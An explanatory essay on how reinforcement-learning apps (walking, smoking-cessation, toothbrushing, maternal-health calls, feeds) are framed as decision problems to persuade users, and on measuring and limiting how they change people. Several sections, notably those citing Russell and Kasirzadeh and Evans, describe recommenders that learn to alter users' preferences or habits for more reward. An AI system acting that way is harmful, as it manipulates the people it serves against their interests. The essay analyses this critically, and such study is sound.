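# Apps that learn to persuade: building them as sequential decision problems, and measuring and limiting how they change their users

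## How an app learns to persuade

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Health researchers use it to find out which message to send, and when, to get a person to walk, brush their teeth or take a pill. Companies that run feeds use it to choose what to show next, with clicks or likes as the score. In both cases, the score depends on what a person does after the program acts. It can go up because the messages fit the person better, or because the person has changed. Users signed up for some of those changes but not others, and it is hard to tell which are which.

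### One day in a walking app

HeartSteps is a research app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes its second version, built for a 90-day trial with people with blood pressure in the stage 1 hypertension range. Participants wear a Fitbit wristband and choose five times of day, roughly two and a half hours apart, when the app may send a walking suggestion suited to the moment. These times correspond to the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and the hour after dinner.

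Suppose that on Tuesday morning the phone's sensors indicate that a participant may be driving. The app sends nothing, because its designers ruled out messages to drivers. At midday she is at work and has hardly moved for half an hour. The program computes a probability of sending a suggestion, say, 0.6, makes a random draw, and sends one. The wristband counts her steps over the next thirty minutes. In mid-afternoon the draw results in no suggestion, but the wristband still counts her steps, so the program can compare her walking with and without a suggestion. Overnight it re-estimates how much a suggestion adds to her walking in each kind of situation, and on Wednesday it uses the new estimates.

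Each part of this day has a standard name. The *state* is the information available at a decision time: her location, the temperature, her steps in the last half hour and yesterday, how active she has been at this hour over the past week, and how many messages she has had recently. The *action* is to send a message or stay silent. The *reward* is the number the program tries to increase. In HeartSteps it is the logarithm of the step count in the following half hour, so an increase from 100 to 200 steps counts about as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict what comes next.

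The program needs the random draw to learn which actions work. If it always took the action that looked best so far, it would never learn that a message after dinner works better than its early data suggested. Trying uncertain actions to learn about them is called *exploration*, and using what the data already support is called *exploitation*. HeartSteps balances the two with Thompson sampling. The program keeps a probability distribution over how much a suggestion helps, and it sends the suggestion with roughly the probability, under that distribution, that sending is better than not sending. Liao and colleagues also keep the probability of sending away from 0 and 1, so that researchers can still compare sending with not sending once the trial is over.

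What remains is how far ahead to count. The usual objective is a discounted sum,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give a helpful way to read it: γ is the chance that the process goes on for another step, so the effective *horizon*, the number of future steps that count, is 1/(1 − γ). With five decision times a day, γ = 0.9 means a horizon of ten steps, or two days, and γ = 0.99 means twenty days.

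The choice of γ can reverse what the program does for the same person. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward is the plain step count. Sending a message now adds 200 steps in the next half hour, but it also irritates the person, which reduces their steps by 30 at each of the next ten decision times. With γ = 0.9, the discounted later losses total about 176 steps, so the best policy is to send the message. With γ = 0.99, they total about 284, so the best policy is not to send it.

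### Bandits and full decision problems

A *contextual bandit* is an MDP with the shortest possible horizon, a single step. The learner picks the action with the best immediate reward in the present context. In a causal diagram, a longer-horizon MDP has an arrow from today's action to tomorrow's state, which the bandit lacks.

Gazi and colleagues point out that the field confusingly uses the same two names for kinds of environment and kinds of algorithm. The distinction matters here because a developer can run a bandit algorithm on people whose later behaviour depends on earlier messages. Gazi and colleagues expect this dependence wherever an app makes many decisions about one person. Such an algorithm still changes its users, but it does not plan those changes or account for any harm they do.

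Even so, health apps mostly use bandits. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), which describes an app that learns when to send notifications about salt to people with high blood pressure, says bandits are the most common learning algorithms of this kind in digital health trials. Marketing and online retail adopted them earlier. Health apps use them because data is scarce. An app gets only a handful of noisy observations a day from each person, who may delete it within weeks, and estimating long-run effects takes far more data than that.

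Liao and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of a long horizon without taking on all of its difficulties. Their program tracks a "dosage" of recent messages as a proxy for burden, the annoyance that repeated prompts cause. At each decision time it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if any suggestion went out since the previous decision time, so a single message loses half its weight in a little under three days. The program then compares the estimated immediate gain from a suggestion with an estimate of how much the suggestion will reduce later walking at the current dosage. If that estimated reduction is set to zero, the program becomes an ordinary bandit. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes recently deployed health systems in similar terms, as bandits with hand-made features such as recent dosage, and criticizes them for lacking an explicit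 model of how the person changes.

### The same parts in clinics, feeds and chatbots

Health researchers had their own terms for this before reinforcement learning arrived. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* defines a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*, or JITAI, as one that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing condition and surroundings. The right time is when a person is at risk, or open to a good change, and is also able and willing to take in a message. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* calls these conditions vulnerability, opportunity and receptivity. Sending no message at other times is therefore part of the treatment.

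Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, break a JITAI into six components, most of which correspond directly to parts of a sequential decision problem. Decision points are the decision times, tailoring variables make up the state, intervention options are the actions, and the decision rule is the policy. The *proximal outcome*, a short-term response such as steps in the next half hour, usually serves as the reward. The sixth component is the *distal outcome*, the lasting result the programme is meant to produce, such as better heart health. Designers often leave it out of the learning problem because it arrives too late for the program to learn from. They assume that more of the proximal outcome leads to more of the distal one.

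The University of Michigan's *Advancing mHealth with artificial intelligence* explains that experts set a standard JITAI's decision rules in advance, so it doesn't need to learn. A personalised JITAI uses reinforcement learning to keep revising those rules from the user's own data.

Recommender systems, the programs that pick items for a feed, fit the same template. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), the state is the user and their history on the platform, the action is the item shown, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more concrete state, a table of clicks by topic over the last hour, six hours, day and so on. Commercial notifications and chatbots can also fit the template, although how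 a developer would define each part depends on the product.

| Part | Walking app | Feed | Shop notifications | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Place, time, recent steps, recent messages | Recent clicks by topic | Past purchases, time since the last alert | The conversation so far and any stored history |
| Action | Send a suggestion or stay silent | Which items to show | Which alert to send, if any | The next reply |
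| Reward | Steps in the next half hour | Clicks, likes, watch time | An opened alert or a sale | A good rating or a return visit |
| Possible change in the user | Enjoys walking more, or tires of the messages | New interests or opinions | Checks the phone unprompted, or mutes it | Relies on the chatbot for more things |

The problem starts with the bottom row. Mathematically, it is just part of the transition from one state to the next, as a change in the weather would be.

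### What the reward leaves out

Engagement and adherence are easily confused in this field. *Engagement* is use of the app itself (opens, clicks, watch time and return visits). *Adherence* is doing what a health programme asks. A HeartSteps participant can read every message without walking, or mute the app and walk every day. Engagement matters as a means, since people can't respond to a message they never see. *mHealth-Based Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Improve the Physical Activity Levels*, a trial protocol for people with spinal cord injury, treats engagement, in the sense of effort invested in the intervention, as critical to whether it works. But engagement can become the goal without anyone deciding that it should. The University of Michigan page describes personalised JITAIs as optimising for "maximum engagement and response", and a commercial feed's reward is often engagement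 alone. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that even a reward for adherence can ignore whether the treatment does any good.

The other pair is *preference* and *habit*. A preference is what a person wants or would choose on reflection. A habit is something they do on a cue, with little thought, and it can persist after the preference that started it has gone or conflict with one they hold now. Many people, for example, check their phones more often than they would like. A click records behaviour, which can have many causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender assigns both students the same state. Research papers sometimes blur these distinctions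 too, and Kasirzadeh and Evans use preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests interchangeably. The distinction between preference and habit matters for a health app because a person who walks only when the phone buzzes may stop when the programme ends.

### Where the worry comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this concern in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes a passage in which he writes that a recommender, like any rational agent, learns to change its surroundings to collect more reward, and that its surroundings in this case are "the user's mind". If some sequence of items changes people so that they click more reliably, and the program counts later clicks, then learning will tend to favour that sequence,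 even if nobody intends harm and the program has no understanding of minds.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes two ways a system can change its users. In one, the system makes people more predictable so that it can guess their clicks more often. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that a more emotional user may be easier to predict. In the other, the system makes people's preferences easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans recount a third route, added by David Krueger and colleagues, in which the system draws in a larger share of people who are easy to serve. This changes the average user without changing any individual.

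This argument is about which behaviour an objective rewards, and it doesn't establish whether any particular feed has behaved that way. Russell goes further, stating that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into being more predictable. He hedges only about the wider effect, saying that this may be adding to polarisation and extremism.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that if each recommended song moves a listener's taste only slightly, a large shift takes very many recommendations, and only a learner with a long horizon can credit the early ones with the eventual gain. A long horizon leads a walking app to hold back a message that would annoy its user, but it can also make it worthwhile for a feed to choose recommendations now that change its reader for later gain. Cutting the horizon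 to one step removes this planning, but it also removes the protection against pestering, and the user may still change anyway.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A general ban on changing users would be unsuitable because some apps are meant to change them. A stop-smoking coach exists to change what people want, and a walking app succeeds if its users come to like walking. Health researchers also use the word "persuasive" without implying blame. In *Machine Learning Methods to Personalize Persuasive Strategies in mHealth Interventions*, Brons, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply it to strategies such as reminders, goal setting, feedback, rewards and education.

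A workable definition is that influence is manipulation if the person would object to it on learning what the system did and why, and persuasion if they would not. This is in line with *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), which argues that preventing all preference change is undesirable because people often consent to such change. It proposes that a recommender should learn its users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which preferences to have, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes.

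The main disagreement is over whether consent is the right test. Kasirzadeh and Evans focus on the system's incentives. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender learning to alter opinions because altered opinions bring more reward later. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a feed steers a reader towards chess because chess players return every day, and the reader is delighted to learn this. The feed would pass a test of consent despite failing one based on incentives. Now suppose a simple bandit, which does not plan ahead, sends so many alerts that its users start checking their phones compulsively, which they hate. The bandit did not send the alerts in order to create the habit, so it mostly passes the incentive test, but it fails the consent test badly.

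Consent looks like the better guide for a health app, because the designers intend to change the user and an incentive to do so is not a defect. But consent has a weakness that rewording cannot fix. People asked after the change judge it with preferences that the system helped to form, and people asked beforehand have to judge preferences they have not yet had.

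## Writing the persuasion task as a decision problem

A developer has to choose a program's state, actions, reward and horizon before it can learn to persuade anyone. These choices also determine which changes in the person the program can plan for, since it can only plan for those its state records. *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) gives a detailed example in Sam, a text-based coach that helps daily smokers prepare to quit. In each session, Sam proposes a small activity, such as keeping track of one's smoking, and tries to persuade the person to do it. Sam asks how much effort they put in at the next session, a few days later.

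### The parts of a virtual coach

The *state* comes from questions that Sam asks before each attempt. Albers and colleagues took most of them from the COM-B model, a psychological theory in which capability, opportunity and motivation determine behaviour. They counted an answer as yes if it was at or above the average for all participants, and as no otherwise. Of eight questions, they kept the three whose answers made the most difference to expected long-run reward. These ask whether the person wants to do the activity, has prompts or reminders to do it, and feels they need to do it. The three answers give eight states, from 000 (all no) to 111 (all yes). The state does not record which appeals the person has already heard.

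The *actions* are five ways of presenting an activity. Sam can appeal to authority (experts recommend it), to commitment (it fits your decision to quit) or to consensus (people like you would agree). Sam can also ask for an action plan of the form "if this situation arises, I will do the activity", or use no persuasion. After an appeal to authority, for instance, Sam asks which other experts would agree. The researchers added such questions because they wanted the coach's influence to last. According to the theory they follow, attitudes last longer and resist counter-arguments better when people have thought a message through.

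The *reward* is based on the effort the person reports, from 0 to 10, and does not depend on whether they stop smoking. Albers and colleagues rescale it so that no effort earns −1, average effort earns 0 and maximum effort earns 1, with values in between scaled linearly. If the average is 5.5, an effort of 8 earns about 0.56 and an effort of 3 earns about −0.45.

The *discount factor* is 0.85, which gives an effective horizon of between six and seven sessions, longer than the study's maximum of five. The researchers wanted Sam to persuade people repeatedly, but they gave nearer rewards more weight because they thought an early failure could make someone less receptive or drive them away.

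To estimate the rest, they collected 2,366 transitions from 671 daily smokers, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. That averages about 59 for each of the 40 combinations of state and action, which explains why they kept the state so small. They then computed the best policy by *value iteration*, which starts by guessing the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward expected from that state onward. For each state, it then finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the likely next states. That sum becomes the new guess, and the calculation repeats until the guesses stop changing.

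### Simulated smokers and real ones

The average reward was −0.52 in state 000 and 0.25 in state 111, and people in either state tended to stay there. Albers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Sam always took the best action, starting with 12.5% of people in each state. After 20 steps, 62.6% were in state 111 and 6.6% were in state 000. A second simulation started with the mix of states observed in the first session. After 100 steps, the mean reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 under an average policy that uses all five actions equally often, and −0.13 under the worst policy.

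No smoker went through 20 sessions, let alone 100. The researchers calculated the long-run figures by applying the same estimated probabilities repeatedly and assuming they never change. They acknowledge that the probabilities might change. Repeating one kind of appeal may weaken it, while repeating an action plan may strengthen the link between the situation and the response. The simulation also favors the best policy, because the researchers computed that policy from the same data that drives the simulation. If one kind of message was followed by good results by chance, it would look better in both the policy calculation and the simulation.

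The aim, in their words, is to move people to "a state in which they are more likely to be successfully persuaded again". Out of context, this is close to Russell's description of what a click-maximising feed does to its readers. The mathematics is the same, but the states and rewards stand for different things. A smoker in state 111 wants to do an exercise that may help them quit, and they were already considering quitting when they joined. Most participants would probably not object if they learned that Sam had tried to move them to this state. The averages also don't show whether people in state 111 are easier to persuade or simply need less persuading.

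*Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* describes a later coach that plans changes in belief more openly. Experts define the competencies people need to quit. The state includes which of these the user considers useful, because people may need convincing before they will do an activity thoroughly. The experts set the goal, and changing the user's beliefs is partly a means of reaching it. This seems defensible for smoking, where the evidence is strong and the user has asked for help, but would be harder to defend where experts and users disagree about the goal.

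The same study, *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022), tested whether planning ahead works on real people. All participants received randomly chosen persuasion for two sessions. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four algorithms, each adding one element to the one before.

| What the algorithm considered | Mean effort, first report | Mean effort, last report |
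|---|---|---|
| The most effective message overall | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| Also the person's current state | 5.54 | 5.46 |
| Also their future states | 5.48 | 5.88 |
| Also their similarity to other users | 5.45 | 5.11 |

The algorithm that planned over future states scored highest, but the differences were small relative to a standard deviation of about 3. The analysis gave only a 39% probability that more elaborate algorithms raised effort more. An exploratory analysis of people who felt more involved in their activities was more favourable to planning, but only for the change between the last two reports. The live policies used different state features from the 2023 model and learned from only 516 transitions, so this was not a direct test of the simulated results. The results do suggest that the choice of message had a modest effect over five sessions.

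Albers and colleagues also raise the ethical problem that a message may be effective while lowering a person's confidence in their own abilities. The live planning algorithm recorded whether people thought they could do the activity, but it would count a loss of confidence only through its effect on later effort. If a message frightened people and they worked just as hard afterwards, the algorithm would not count their fear against the message.

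### When it pays to change the person first

The 2022 paper uses a story to explain the case for planning. A woman wants her friend Martha to start running, but Martha has no running shoes. If the woman tells her how to buy some, Martha may not exercise this week, but later encouragement is much more likely to work.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that a person is in either a low or a high state of receptiveness. In the low state, a reminder earns 0.3 and changes nothing. A motivating message earns only 0.1, but it moves the person to the high state with probability 0.5. The high state earns 0.8 at every step, for ever. With discount factor γ, the values are:

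- High state: H = 0.8/(1 − γ)
- Low state, always reminding: 0.3/(1 − γ)
- Low state, motivating until it works: M = 0.1 + γ(0.5H + 0.5M), so M = (0.1 + 0.5γH)/(1 − 0.5γ)

At Sam's discount factor of 0.85, H is about 5.3. Reminding is worth 2.0 and motivating about 4.1, so the best policy gives up some reward now to change the person. A bandit compares only the immediate rewards, 0.3 for reminding and 0.1 for motivating, and keeps sending reminders. Motivating becomes the better choice above a discount factor of about 0.44, so changing the person is worthwhile even with an effective horizon of less than two steps.

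The result depends on the motivating messages continuing to work. At a discount factor of 0.85, they are better than reminders as long as each one has more than about a 7% chance of moving the person. If people tire of them and the chance falls below that, reminders become better, but a planner still using a 50% chance will keep sending motivating messages.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the high state represents. It could be a smoker's growing confidence that they can quit, or an anxiety that only opening the app relieves. If both earn 0.8, the best policy is the same.

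### Choosing between a bandit and an MDP

Designers have formulated similar tasks in different ways. Of the 27 physical-activity projects that Brons and colleagues reviewed, three used reinforcement learning to time reminders. HeartSteps used a contextual bandit, PAUL used an MDP, and Power2DM, which is for people with diabetes, used both.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* offers a compromise, an MDP small enough to learn from one patient's data. It represents the patient's capacity to take part as a single number, *x*, which changes from day to day:

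tomorrow's *x* = *a* × today's *x* + *b* (if the app recommended a treatment) + *c* (if the patient did it) + noise

The higher *x* is, the more likely the patient is to follow a recommendation. The term *b* is the effect of being asked, which is negative if requests are a burden. *c* is the effect of doing the treatment, which is negative if it tires the patient and positive if it builds a habit or confidence. A message count like the one in HeartSteps cannot separate these effects, because it records only what the app sent, not what the person did. A planner that models both effects can ask less of a patient now so that they stay willing to follow later recommendations.

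The researchers tested their algorithm on synthetic patients built from trial data on sitting at work. Choosing the best immediate action did well enough for some patients, but planning helped others considerably. The new algorithm did two to three times better than the next best on *regret*, the reward lost by not following the best possible policy, averaged over the worst cases. A developer may therefore need to know which kind of patient an app will serve before deciding whether planning is worth the effort.

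This model also shows a general way to handle responses that change over time. A person who ignores the tenth message after welcoming the first looks unpredictable if the state leaves out the earlier messages. Once a variable such as *x* carries their effect forward, fixed rules can describe the decline. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) applies a similar idea to bandits, with effects that fade and recover. But the rules stay fixed. In the patient model, *a*, *b* and *c* never change for a given person, so the model can't represent a prompt becoming more irritating after a bereavement or a new job. It also assumes the app can fully observe *x* by asking daily questions, which are themselves a burden.

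### Treating the user as a planner

The user can also be modelled as someone with plans of their own. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) gives the user a separate MDP, with its own rewards and discount factor. In its example, a user having physiotherapy for an injured shoulder moves step by step towards recovery. Exercising is a burden, recovery brings a large reward, and each time the user skips the exercises they may give up for good. The user exercises if the discounted reward of recovery, minus the burden of getting there, is greater than the value of giving up.

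Under the paper's formula, a more short-sighted user exercises only when closer to recovery. By default, recovery has a reward of 10, each attempt −1 and giving up 0, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. With these values, a user with a discount factor of 0.9 will exercise when up to four steps from recovery, while a user with a discount factor of 0.1 will do so only at the last step.

The app can act on the user's reasons for exercising or skipping. It can reduce the burden by helping them plan, or add a penalty for quitting, such as the loss of a streak. It can make the future more vivid by describing the later effects of skipping today, or raise their confidence with graphs of their progress. Shin and colleagues find that the best policy has two phases. When the user is far from recovery, the app should work on the burden or the penalty for quitting, because foresight and confidence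 can only be raised so far, which may not be enough. Closer to recovery, it should usually work on whatever is holding that user back, such as short-sightedness or lack of confidence.

Methods that work however far the user is from the goal can also work when the exercises do not serve that goal. A user who dreads losing a streak will exercise even if the exercises do nothing for the shoulder. In this model, the app's reward is 1 when the user exercises and −1 when they do not, so exercise motivated by fear of loss earns the same reward as exercise motivated by better understanding.

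Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, develop the idea further and change the app's reward. The app now gains reward when the user reaches the goal, and loses reward when the user quits or the app intervenes. They keep the model of the person very simple because an app may have only tens or hundreds of interactions to learn from. By their standard, a simple model is good enough if it leads to the same best interventions as the true one, even if it gets the person's behaviour wrong.

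They call a person's rewards or discount factor "maladapted" if the best policy under them never reaches the person's stated goal. Sometimes the label is fair, since many people want to finish their physiotherapy and fail to. But it also covers someone who tried the exercises, found them very painful and reasonably decided to stop. In the model, the stated goal is authoritative and conduct that conflicts with it is the fault, even though people change their minds.

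Both papers assume that an intervention affects the user for a single step, after which their foresight or sense of burden returns to its old value. Shin and colleagues justify this by noting that the strongest detectable effects are usually brief, and leave longer-lasting effects as an open question. The assumption makes planning easier but rules out lasting changes, good or bad, in what the user wants.

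### Sharing out calls among many people

Some programmes have to decide whom to persuade. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too many to call them all. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year project to choose whom to call, using a system that has served more than 350,000 mothers.

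They use a *restless multi-armed bandit*, which is a large collection of small MDPs, one for each woman, with a shared limit on actions. A woman is "engaged" in a week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each engaged week and 0 otherwise. The bandit is "restless" because women move between the two states even when no one calls them. The program uses details such as age, education and income to estimate how likely each woman is to move, with and without a call.

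Computing the best plan for all the women together is infeasible, so the program ranks them by a score called the Whittle index. The index is based on a hypothetical bonus that the planner receives for every week it does not call a particular woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that makes not calling her as good as calling her, so it measures what a call to her is worth. Each week, the health workers call the women with the highest indices.

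This differs from calling the women most likely to drop out. Suppose, looking only one week ahead, that a call raises one woman's chance of listening from 90% to 92%, another's from 30% to 60% and a third's from 5% to 6%. The second woman gets the call because it raises her chance most, even though the third is at greatest risk of dropping out. This uses scarce calls efficiently, but it could leave the hardest-to-reach women without calls week after week.

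The first trial lasted seven weeks and included 23,003 women. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports about 30% fewer drops in engagement than in the comparison groups. The advantage was clear over making no such calls, but less certain over calling women in rotation (p = 0.098). In a later trial with 9,000 women, training the program to predict the women's behaviour accurately reduced the drops by 10%, whereas training it directly to choose useful calls reduced them by 31%.

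Verma and colleagues then looked for effects on health. Interviewers who did not know which women had received calls spoke to 1,554 respondents. The score for still taking calcium after the birth rose from 0.244 to 0.306 (p = 0.041), and the score for iron rose from 0.234 to 0.283 (p = 0.098). Verma and colleagues call both improvements significant, but the p-value for iron is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The answers are self-reported, but they are still better evidence of benefit than listening figures alone.

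A two-state model leaves out much about each woman. In *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested whether this week's state is enough to predict the next, as the Markov assumption requires. The fit improved by about 10% when they used two weeks of history and by up to 23% with seven. We should expect some improvement, because models with more history have more parameters and the researchers seem to have fitted and scored them on the same data. Still, a woman who has just missed her first message probably differs from one who has missed six in a row.

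Danassis and colleagues therefore replaced the two-state model with a forecast from each woman's history. The method predicts how long she will keep listening with one call and with none, and compares the two. They chose a single call because women typically receive at most one in three months. In a re-analysis of data from 2,252 women, the new method reached more than twice as many women at high risk of dropping out as the deployed method did. Because the forecast relies on past behaviour, it can be wrong if women start to respond differently to calls. Both methods treat the women as independent, so they ignore any effect that one woman's experience has on her neighbours.

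### Starting from a language model

A new app has no data from its own users. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested whether language models could provide a substitute. They gave each model a description of a user's state and the app's action, and asked it to predict the reward and the user's next state. They trained policies on these predictions, then tested the policies on simulated users built from the real data of four earlier studies, including the one with Sam.

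All the policies beat the worst or random policies, and the best language models did about as well as people who made the same predictions. Persuasion was one of the hardest tasks. For Sam's users, only one of the five models predicted better than simple rules such as assuming average effort, and the human raters did worse than those rules. Small changes in prompt wording also made a large difference. Beyond about 200 predictions per action, more predictions hardly helped, which suggests that the models' errors about the users were systematic. Estimates from between 40 and 200 real observations per action were more accurate than those from any of the language models.

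The five models were all open-weight and from 2024. The researchers doubt that better models would help much, because the best of the five already match human raters. But the real data shows that human guesses are not an upper limit.

Real data can also mislead if it comes only from an app's first weeks. In the 2022 experiment, the more elaborate algorithms did worse for people who felt less involved in their activities. Albers and colleagues suspect this was because the algorithms had learned from the first two sessions, when Sam was new and most people were still curious. They suggest giving those early responses less weight.

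## Choosing what the system is rewarded for

Sam's reward came from people's reports of their own effort. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, can measure behaviour directly because its toothbrush has sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the user normally brushes, the program decides whether to send a message. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how they designed the program's reward.

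### Brushing quality minus a cost

The researchers score each brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds the user brushes and P is the number of seconds they press too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 120. The cap of 180 stops the program from encouraging people to over-brush. The team also considered scoring how evenly people brush the four parts of the mouth, but the toothbrush captured this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. As a result, two minutes spent on one side of the mouth count as much as two minutes spread over all of it.

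If the program learned from Q alone, it would tend to send too many messages. The researchers assume that a message never makes the next brushing session worse, so a bandit has no reason to hold back. They therefore train it on R = Q − C, where C is a cost for messaging someone who has had many messages recently. The cost is zero when the program stays silent. When it sends a message,

C = 100 × [b > 111 and a > 0.5] + 100 × [a > 0.8],

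where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not. Here b is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and a is the share of the week's 14 decision times at which the program sent a message. Both averages favour recent events, so the latest decision time counts for about 11% and the oldest for about 4%. The 0.5 threshold applies only to people who already brush well, because the team believes they lose patience sooner. The figure of 111 is the median brushing time, in seconds, from an earlier study.

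For example, a user's recent brushing quality might average 125. If she gets a message every evening and none in the morning, a is about 0.48 when the next evening message is due, so that message carries no penalty. By the following morning a has risen to about 0.52, and an extra message would carry a penalty of 100. If she gets messages both morning and evening, a is 1 and each further message carries a penalty of 200.

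Suppose a message would raise tonight's quality from 120 to 140. With evening messages only, the program compares 140 with 120 and sends it. With two messages a day, the penalty of 200 reduces the 140 to −60, which is less than 120, so the program doesn't send it. No message could justify that penalty, because Q can never rise by more than 180. For someone whose quality averages 80, the penalty would be zero with evening messages only and 100 with two a day.

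The limit is less strict in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The program fits a linear model to the rewards it has seen, and a straight line can only approximate a sudden jump at 0.5 or 0.8. In the simulations, the researchers also kept the probability of sending a message between 10% and 90%.

### Why a cost can replace planning

A program that plans over a full MDP sends a message when

immediate gain in Q > γ × (future value after silence − future value after a message).

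The right-hand side is the harm that the message does to later brushing, for example by making the user ignore the next one. A bandit treats this harm as zero. But a bandit that learns from R sends a message only when the immediate gain in Q is greater than C, so C stands in for the missing future term. Experts set C in advance, whereas the HeartSteps program estimates its similar term. C also depends on how well the person has been brushing.

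Trella and colleagues chose this shortcut partly because data is scarce, with only 140 decision times per user. A bandit is also less likely to break down during a trial, when researchers cannot freely change it. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the version used in a trial from September 2023 to July 2024 kept the same general design.

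To choose the two weights of 100, the team simulated 72 users based on brushing records from 13 real people. Those people had received no messages, so the researchers had to invent the benefit of a message and how it wears off. Simulated users who received too many messages responded less to later ones for at least a week. The loss of response was mild, moderate or complete, depending on the version of the simulation. Setting both weights to zero gave the worst brushing in every comparison.

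That result is weaker than it sounds, because the simulated users tired of messages at the same thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulation shows that the cost helps if the experts are right about when people tire, but it doesn't test whether they are. The best weights also varied with the severity of the effect, so the team chose intermediate values as a compromise. Zhao recommends treating this kind of sensitivity as a main result. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and should not simply choose the policy that performs best.

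The cost term is meant only to keep the user responsive to later messages, because those messages produce more brushing. Someone who hates the messages but obeys them adds nothing to the cost beyond what the message count already implies. If a shop replaced brushing quality with purchases, the same formula would keep customers responsive to sales alerts, whether or not they wanted to spend less.

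A penalty for harm also lets the system cause that harm when the benefit is large enough. For this reason, Zhao warns against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. An outright ban, like the HeartSteps rule against messaging people while they are driving, avoids this problem.

### Learning how quickly people tire

The Oralytics team had to guess when messages wear off. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* describes a bandit that estimates this from data. Each kind of message has its own freshness, x, which typically falls when the app uses the message and recovers when it does not. In the simplest version,

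expected reward = θ + βx

next x = Ax + B (if the app used the message) + K.

The number θ is the part of the message's effect that does not wear off, and it is the same for everyone. The other numbers can differ from person to person, so one user may tire quickly and another slowly.

As an invented example, let θ = 1, β = 4, A = 0.8, B = −0.2 and K = 0.2, and let the reward be extra minutes of standing. A fresh prompt to stand up, with x = 1, adds 5 minutes. After five uses in a row, x has fallen to about 0.33 and the prompt adds only 2.3 minutes. After five rests, x has then recovered to about 0.78 and the prompt adds 4.1 minutes. A different prompt, such as one to take a short walk, has its own x and stays fresh in the meantime.

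The researchers fitted this kind of model to a workplace trial in which office workers could receive a prompt to stand or move every 30 minutes. The reward was the fall in sitting time from the half hour before each decision to the half hour after it. The researchers report that, in simulations based on the fitted model, the new algorithm gained almost one more minute of standing per half hour than the next best method, and that an older algorithm built on the same model performed almost as well throughout. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from modelling fatigue at all, though the simulated workers tired exactly as the model assumes.

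This approach improves on a fixed penalty if people differ in how fast they tire, but its purpose is still only to keep them responsive.

### Opening an app instead of eating less salt

Toothbrushing is unusual because a sensor can measure something close to the behaviour that matters. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, had no such sensor for salt intake. When a participant's phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant, the trial's program decides whether to send a notification. The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

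*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* explains why the team settled for this measure. Frequent questions about food would burden participants, who might skip them or answer inaccurately. Laboratory tests of salt intake could not give a result for each shop visit. Opening the app at least suggests that someone is looking for a low-salt option, and a 30-minute window allows time for this without counting too many occasions when people open the app for other reasons.

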